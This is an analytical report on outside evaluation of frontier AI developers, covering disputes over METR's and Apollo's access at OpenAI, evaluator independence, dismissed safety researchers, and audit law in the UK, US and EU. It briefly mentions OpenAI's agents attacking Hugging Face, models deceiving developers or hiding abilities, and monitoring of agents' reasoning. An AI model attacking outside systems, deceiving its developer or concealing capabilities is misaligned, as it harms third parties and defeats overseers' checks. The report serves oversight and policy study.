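METR's proposal for an alignment assessment envisions "a broad survey of misalignment", as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement, but the agreed study covers a single training run. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, using Hugging Face as its example.

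The largest run is a reasonable place to start, particularly if METR can search it freely. But if a certain kind of misbehaviour arises in three of a developer's ten training runs, an evaluator that studies one run chosen at random has a 70% chance of missing it, however carefully it works. The largest run might be more or less revealing than a random one, and METR can't find out which without looking at others. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, called the METR study extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

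The risk of leaks is a better argument for controlling what evaluators take away than for restricting what they see. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and still gave six outsiders broad access, using Anthropic's hardware. Its agreement with METR is too recent to show whether such access is safe. The lack of standards explains why the agreements differ so much, but it isn't a reason to choose narrow terms over broad ones.

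### Who pays the evaluator

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about evaluators' independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

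Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition. In 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to help other companies adopt AI and to form a group of 30,000 people trained to use Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. It also expected its business with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the coming year.

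A consultancy can have a reason to be lenient even if its evaluation fee is the same whatever it finds. For example, a firm might earn $100 million a year from evaluating a developer and $1 billion from helping customers use the developer's products. If a harsh report cost it a tenth of its revenue from those customers, it would lose as much as the whole evaluation fee. The letter's second condition addresses this incentive, which the third alone would not.

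Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent. In the long term, it wants the funding to come from pooled or government sources. That would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat trial, but the factories there also lost the right to choose their auditors. AI companies that paid into a common fund could still favour lenient evaluators if they kept choosing their own.

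METR is paying for its own work at Anthropic. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three conditions don't cover such ties, which probably put less pressure on an evaluator than a large consulting contract would. METR's critical review of Anthropic in May is also some evidence against favouritism. But donors with a stake in one developer could influence how an evaluator compares it with a rival.

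An evaluator that hopes to sell itself to the company it is assessing has a reason to please that company. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal makes this less of a worry in Goodfire's case, but a contract could remove the problem by barring the company from buying its evaluator for some years after an evaluation.

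### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the attack. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns, and declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three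 Safety Researchers*, reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The researchers call this a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

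Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. Both accounts could also be partly true. Someone whose job is to answer an investigator's questions could break a confidentiality rule while doing that job, particularly if the rule is vague.

The dismissals could make audits harder whichever account is right. Other employees know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, but they don't know which remark or document was the problem.

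Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Wang made this argument in her post, warning that staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside groups.

Written permission would help, and Apollo's agreement provides some by allowing authorised employees to discuss confidential subjects with Apollo. The agreement also requires a record of formal conversations, which could protect an employee against a false accusation but could also discourage criticism if managers can read it. Anthropic's general encouragement to talk to METR involves fewer formalities, but would give an employee less proof of permission in a dispute.

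Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it signed one with METR about six weeks later, although for less than METR had proposed.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. TechCrunch reported his complaint on 4 December, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) gives a detailed account of the exchange. Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models act as their developers intend.

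Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as to transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* instead attributes the statement that Apollo could ask for more access to Meinke.

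The two descriptions may refer to the same thing. Chen confirmed that the run was reinforcement learning, which is one stage of training, so it could be OpenAI's largest such run and still be one part of one model's training. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that another OpenAI employee described it as the whole training history of a frontier model. That employee's description would make Meinke's "one part" misleading, but it is hard to reconcile with Chen's.

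How much the limit matters depends on which of the four claims Apollo is assessing. Records from one reinforcement learning run are good evidence about whether that run rewarded subversion. Apollo could also test versions of the model saved during the run, and check whether monitors catch suspicious reasoning in the transcripts. But Apollo can't learn from the run what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work, which is the third claim, or whether training gave other models an incentive to subvert.

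The November announcement supports Meinke on one point. It promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" in the first stage, which suggests more than one model. But "selected" does not specify which ones, and Chen was talking about initial access, which OpenAI could widen later in the four months.

Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced and not enough for its task. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That seems too pessimistic if Apollo is willing to answer a narrower question. Apollo could reach a conclusion about one training run and decline to give one about internal use, much as a financial auditor can qualify an opinion instead of disclaiming it. But readers might mistake the narrow conclusion for a general one.

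Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. A dated list of what Apollo asked for, what it received and why OpenAI refused the rest would settle most of the argument without revealing trade secrets. Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work should allow it to publish something close to such a list.

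On 5 December Infobae reported that the outcome depended on continuing negotiations and on Apollo's final report, which had no publication date.

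## Legal rights of access and duties to supply information

Apollo has to negotiate with OpenAI because no law in force in December 2026 entitles it to access. Auditors of company accounts often have stronger legal protection. In Britain, for example, a manager who lies to an auditor can go to prison. Lawmakers have begun to write access rules for AI, and experience with older laws gives some idea of which rules are likely to work.

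### Company auditors

Under section 499 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can see the company's books at any time and demand "such information or explanations as he thinks necessary for the performance of his duties". Officers, employees and British subsidiaries have to answer, as does anyone who was an officer or employee at the time in question. A finance director who has resigned, for example, must still answer questions about their time in the job.

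Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on an important point faces up to two years in prison, but failing to answer without delay carries only a fine of up to £1,000, with a defence if answering was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court to order an answer, and must state in the audit report if they did not receive necessary information. Lenders and investors read that report, so for most companies such a statement is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

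These rights work best when the auditor knows what to ask for. Section 418 helps bring out information the auditor hasn't thought to request. Each director must state in the yearly directors' report that, as far as they know, the auditor is aware of all relevant information, and that they have taken the steps they should have to make sure of this. A knowingly or recklessly false statement can also lead to prison, so directors have a strong reason to volunteer such information.

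American securities law relies more on the company's need for an audit. A listed company must file audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not accept a disclaimer of opinion, so a company that withholds too much evidence can't meet its filing duty. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers from making false statements to the auditor or leaving out important facts. Neither they nor people acting under their direction may "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the auditor. The SEC can seek fines in court, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations.

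A legal right to information does not guarantee that auditors will exercise it. German law entitles auditors to explanations and makes it a crime to give them false ones. Yet for three years EY, Wirecard's auditor, relied on what the company's trustee told it without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the company's cash.

### Public auditors

National audit offices have agreed, through their international body INTOSAI, on principles for access to information. Its Lima Declaration of 1977 says that an audit office should have access to all records on financial management, and that either the law or the office should set deadlines for supplying them. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 calls for "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access". Neither declaration binds a government, so an audit office's actual powers depend on national law.

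The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has one of the clearest procedures for dealing with a refusal. Under section 716 of title 31 of the US Code, agencies must give the GAO's head, the Comptroller General, the information he or she requires about their activities and finances. If a record doesn't arrive within a reasonable time, the procedure has three steps:

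1. The Comptroller General sends a written request. The agency's head has 20 days to reply, describing the record and the reason for withholding it.
2. If the agency still refuses, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue.

The first step is valuable even if the agency never gives in, because the GAO then knows that the record exists.

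Suing has been less useful to the GAO. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of whom his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, had no standing to bring it, and the GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress gave the GAO a clearer legal right to sue. The GAO still can't sue over certain intelligence records, or if the President or the budget director certifies that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

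A right to records is also of little use when the records are poor or the staff who keep them are overstretched. The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 gives auditors of English councils a right to documents and makes obstructing an auditor an offence, yet almost half of the 2023/24 opinions were disclaimers caused by the backstop.

### Platform audits and researcher access in the European Union

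The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. They must give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises", answer questions and refrain from hampering the work. An auditor who can't examine something has to explain why in the report. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

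In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, since the auditor and the Commission could have reached opposite conclusions, but it left readers without an independent opinion on the duties most in doubt.

Article 40 also lets researchers who pass vetting by national regulators request internal data to study risks to society. The company has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. A separate rule requires companies to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public.

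The Commission has enforced the rule on public data, though slowly. It opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches. One was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect public data automatically. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made requesting data so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data.

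A two-year dispute over access is tolerable for a study of a platform that will still be running when the dispute ends. An evaluator with 20 working days before a model's release needs any dispute settled within days. A fine two years later would come too late for that evaluation, though it could make the company more careful about the next one.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers in the city from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Those that do must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law gives the auditor no right to data, so they must work with what the employer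 or the tool's vendor supplies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace a person's judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

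A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

Of the main laws and bills on frontier AI, only the EU's currently lets anyone outside a developer demand access to a model.

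| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who can demand access | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside evaluator | No duty to give access |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No outside evaluator | No duty to give access |
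| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Auditor or licensed verifier hired by the developer | $1 million per violation per day |

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

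The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and can request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The request must set a deadline, give reasons and state the fines for failing to provide access, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*. The fines also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests, so a provider can break the law by leaving out 15 of 20 incident records. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled, under a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024).

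In 2026 the European Commission issued detailed rules on how it conducts evaluations and imposes fines. An earlier draft would have let the Commission inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as its source code, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

These powers belong to the Commission. A group like Apollo benefits from them only if the Commission appoints it, and can't use Article 92 to settle its own dispute with a developer.

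Private evaluators get more access under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or it couldn't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get suitable access, which can include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

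That is close to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Evaluators also can't enforce it. Anthropic had already signed when outside evaluators got far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the code recommends. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under these provisions then, so evaluations since August 2026 are a fairer test of the code.

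### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that none were.

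New York's law is similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new state office can write further rules. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates wanted mandatory audits in both states, but neither legislature kept the requirement.

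Both laws could still help an evaluator by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and neither limits this ban to public statements. A developer that lied to a visiting evaluator about a dangerous test result would probably break California's law today. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The ban excludes reasonable statements made in good faith, and it probably doesn't apply to a developer that says nothing.

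California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires reports within 72 hours. Auditors could compare these reports with a developer's own list of incidents, but both states exempt the reports from public-records requests.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would count only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably dispute whether the attack fits that category.

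### Audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees SB 315 as a move from asking companies to document their safety practices to asking them to show that the practices work, and compares it to the EU's platform audits.

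The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois General Assembly bill, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

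"Materials" clearly includes documents. It is less clear whether the term includes a model the auditor could test or employees the auditor could question, because the act mentions neither. The DSA's audit article specifically covers premises and oral questions.

The auditor's access also depends on what the audit must check, which is mainly whether the developer follows its own framework. Suppose a framework promises one test for a dangerous ability before each release, and the developer ran the test six times. The auditor can clearly demand the result the developer relied on, but has a weaker claim to the other five. The best argument for seeing them is that the audit also covers the act's ban on misleading statements, and a published summary could be misleading if it mentions only the most favourable of the six results.

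If the developer refuses access, the auditor has no express right to go to court. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Refusing access isn't a listed violation, but failing to have the audit the act requires is. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials doesn't qualify, and a judge would have to decide.

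The attorney general would have to hear about the refusal first. The auditor's report must describe what information the auditor reviewed, but the act doesn't expressly require it to list what the developer withheld. Financial auditing standards would require the auditor to disclose a serious restriction on access, and there is a good argument that they apply because the act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards".

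The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends that version to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, so readers should at least learn that something is missing.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would fix several of these weaknesses. Six House members from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September.

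The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of audit. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor would have a right to timely access to personnel, systems and records.

Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer follows its own framework. It would report at least every six months.

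| | Illinois auditor | Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Records, personnel, systems and other necessary information, on request |
| Restrictions by the developer | Security rules, such as limits on notes and copying | Reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect secrets |
| Limits on access | No express duty to report them | The report must describe any material limit |
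| Who receives the full report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |
| Disputes over redactions | No procedure | The government reviews them within 30 days |

The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. But developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, as factories did under Gujarat's ordinary system.

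The fines grow with delay. A developer that withheld a necessary record for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.15% of revenue, compared with 0.005% for Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million and 3% for the EU's maximum. A court could also order the developer to comply, which is more useful than a fine to a verifier whose report is due.

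Verifiers would also have a reason to insist on access. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful.

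The verifier still gets access only "upon request", so it may never see a test it hasn't heard of. The bill has no equivalent of the British directors' statement that the auditor knows everything relevant. Its ban on false statements is also weaker than California's, because it covers only knowingly false statements in the reports developers publish about their models. A separate rule covers what developers tell the government after an assessment, but neither rule makes it an offence to mislead the verifier.

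That could matter because the sponsors want a single national standard (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If the bill replaced state laws completely, evaluators would gain much better access but have weaker protection against lies.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late unless events are recorded as they happen. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years. This preserves what a verifier has already examined, but to preserve what the next one might need, a law would have to specify which tests and incidents developers must record as they happen.

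### Government testing before release

Another federal bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for early government access and ruled out mandatory licensing.

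Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He may be right about weapons and cyberattacks, where much of the relevant information is classified. But the review would focus on those dangers, so it wouldn't replace an audit of whether a developer's monitoring works or its incident records are complete.

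A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. However, it could release anyway if the government missed its 30-day deadline. If the 30 days began before all the information had arrived, a developer could gain by holding some of it back until day 25. The incentive to delay would disappear if the period began only once the NSA had everything it needed.

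### Employees as a source of evidence

Laws that protect whistleblowers can help auditors learn of evidence they don't know to request. An employee who saw a test run can reveal that it took place, even if it appears on no list. At Wirecard, whistleblowers brought this kind of undisclosed information to light.

California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the state's AI law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency management agency.

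Neither list includes outside evaluators. These provisions would therefore not have covered anything that the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI told METR, although other employment laws might have. An employee who thinks an evaluator has received incomplete records is safer telling the attorney general, who may know much less about AI and isn't writing the evaluation. A simple amendment could add auditors, at least for information within the scope of an audit.

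Illinois's audit rule could make the state's whistleblower protection more useful from 2028. Developers will then have a legal duty to give auditors the necessary materials, so an employee who reports that a developer hid some of them will be reporting a violation. In California, a developer that hides such materials from a voluntary evaluator breaks no access rule.

California makes it easier for an employee to win in court. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The Illinois act has no such rule of its own, though it leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place.

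Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the reporting employee. California's law already contains almost the same requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes further. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as the firm notes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft, has a section against retaliation.

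### Testing without the developer's permission

Researchers can also test a public model without asking its developer, but they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). To find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for help with one, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

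In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, since a suspension takes effect at once and requires almost no effort or expense from the developer.

Companies object that they can't tell researchers from attackers, because both send the same requests. They also cite users' privacy. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said it had to act under a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the agreement did not prevent research in the public interest.

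Researchers are hard to identify, which is a good reason not to protect everyone who claims to be one, but a weaker reason to reject a safe harbour that requires registration. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that developers wouldn't have to choose their own critics. The EU already has a similar system, in which national regulators vet researchers who want platforms' internal data.

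American copyright law does little to help external auditors gain access to AI systems. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI bias and other harms from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and terms of use, which an exemption wouldn't change.

Even a researcher with a safe harbour depends on the developer's servers. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that people who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind it were never more than partly independent. The sample is small, but the same problem would arise elsewhere. A developer that can't suspend a researcher's account could still withdraw the model or raise its price. A safe harbour also wouldn't give the researcher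 access to models that the developer uses only internally.

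## Proposed access levels and technical ways to share evidence securely

Laws and contracts tend to describe an evaluator's access with words like "suitable" or "reasonably necessary", which a developer and an evaluator can read very differently. In January 2026 two groups of researchers proposed levels of access that would make such terms more specific. Both proposals tie the strength of an evaluator's conclusion to how much access the evaluator had. Developers will probably resist the higher levels unless they can protect their trade secrets, so engineers are working on ways to share evidence securely.

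### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model, its output probabilities and reasoning, and written statements from the developer | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
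| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, incident records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the developer's test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
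| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a developer reports that its new model did badly on a test of hacking ability. At AAL-1, the auditor can run its own hacking tests but largely has to accept the developer's account of its results. At AAL-2, it can rerun some of the developer's tests and check whether the developer reported only the most reassuring results. At AAL-3, it can also compare the developer's list of models with records of the computing power the company used, to look for a stronger model that the developer left out. At AAL-4, it checks that nobody has tampered with the hardware that produced those records.

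The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they rely on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. An AAL-2 audit of a company that deceived its auditors as Wirecard did could easily end in a clean report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more on their partnership. Developing the methods is a bigger obstacle. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 could be reached in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon.

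A conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within weeks. Under the proposal, an audit's certificate would therefore lapse, or drop to a lower level, when the developer makes a major change to the model or its safeguards.

Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organizations would gain from deeper access, so its cost estimates and timetable deserve some caution. This doesn't affect the argument that an auditor who sees only samples can't rule out problems elsewhere.

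### Access levels based on the European code

Charnock and colleagues address the narrower task of testing one model for dangerous abilities. They start from the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access and recognises three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match an access level (AL) to each standard, and each level includes everything the one below it provides.

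| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries to versions with and without safeguards, and the model's reasoning | Topics in the training data, the safeguards and how well they perform, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL2, state of the art | Output probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's data, responses of the safety filters | Settings in normal use, detailed test methods | At least 20 |
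| AL3, more innovative | Activations, gradients, full access to the safety filters | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

AL1 gives basic assurance, because the evaluator will probably find only obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues think it might be enough for a minor update. AL2 suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, since the evaluator can test the safeguards harder and measure results more reliably. AL3 is for when the release decision depends on the evaluation. It lets the evaluator look for abilities that a model is hiding and check the developer's safety claims against its full test reports.

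Even AL1 would improve on the access some evaluators have had, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in its three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6. At the other end of the scale, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Goodfire's later agreement with OpenAI is a partial exception.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Output probabilities, for instance, save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. Extra documents don't make up for a lack of time, because an evaluator with five days can't read them all.

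The match between these levels and the code is the researchers' interpretation, and they accept that others may read the code differently. Their levels also don't correspond to the AALs. For example, AAL-1 includes output probabilities, which an evaluator gets only at AL2. More importantly, an AL describes what an evaluator receives about one model, while an AAL rates a conclusion that can cover a whole company. An evaluator with AL3 access could know one model thoroughly without knowing whether the company was training a more dangerous one.

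### The developers' case for outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, argues that outside assessment complements a developer's own safety work but can't replace it. Internal teams know the model and how the company built it. Outsiders can check the developer's tests, run different ones, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

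An outsider can check a test by running it again. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this often reveals subtle problems, such as scoring mistakes or results that depend on small details of wording. An outsider can also review the developer's written argument that a model is safe, but such documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 support doing both, since Anthropic's experiments on the model's activations revealed different kinds of misbehaviour than Andon Labs' simulated business did.

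The Frontier Model Forum also holds that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it is a poor rule for checking whether the evidence is complete if the developer decides what assessors need. In the Forum's account, developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

### Supervised work and secure rooms

A company that wants to buy a competitor faces a similar problem, because it needs to study the competitor's secrets before the sale is certain. Such companies often use a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space for sensitive files. They may also appoint a clean team, whose members stay out of decisions where the secrets would give them a conflict of interest.

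Brundage and colleagues suggest the same methods for AI audits. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices or on devices that the developer monitors, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. Another option is to split the work so that no single auditor learns everything.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider a mixed team of a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. The company could then give each member a different level of access. This lowers the risk of a leak, but if only the insider sees the most sensitive evidence, the outsiders again depend on someone the company employs.

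Supervision can also spoil a test, because a developer that can watch the evaluator's screen can read the test questions and later train a model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that protect the developer's secrets and stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

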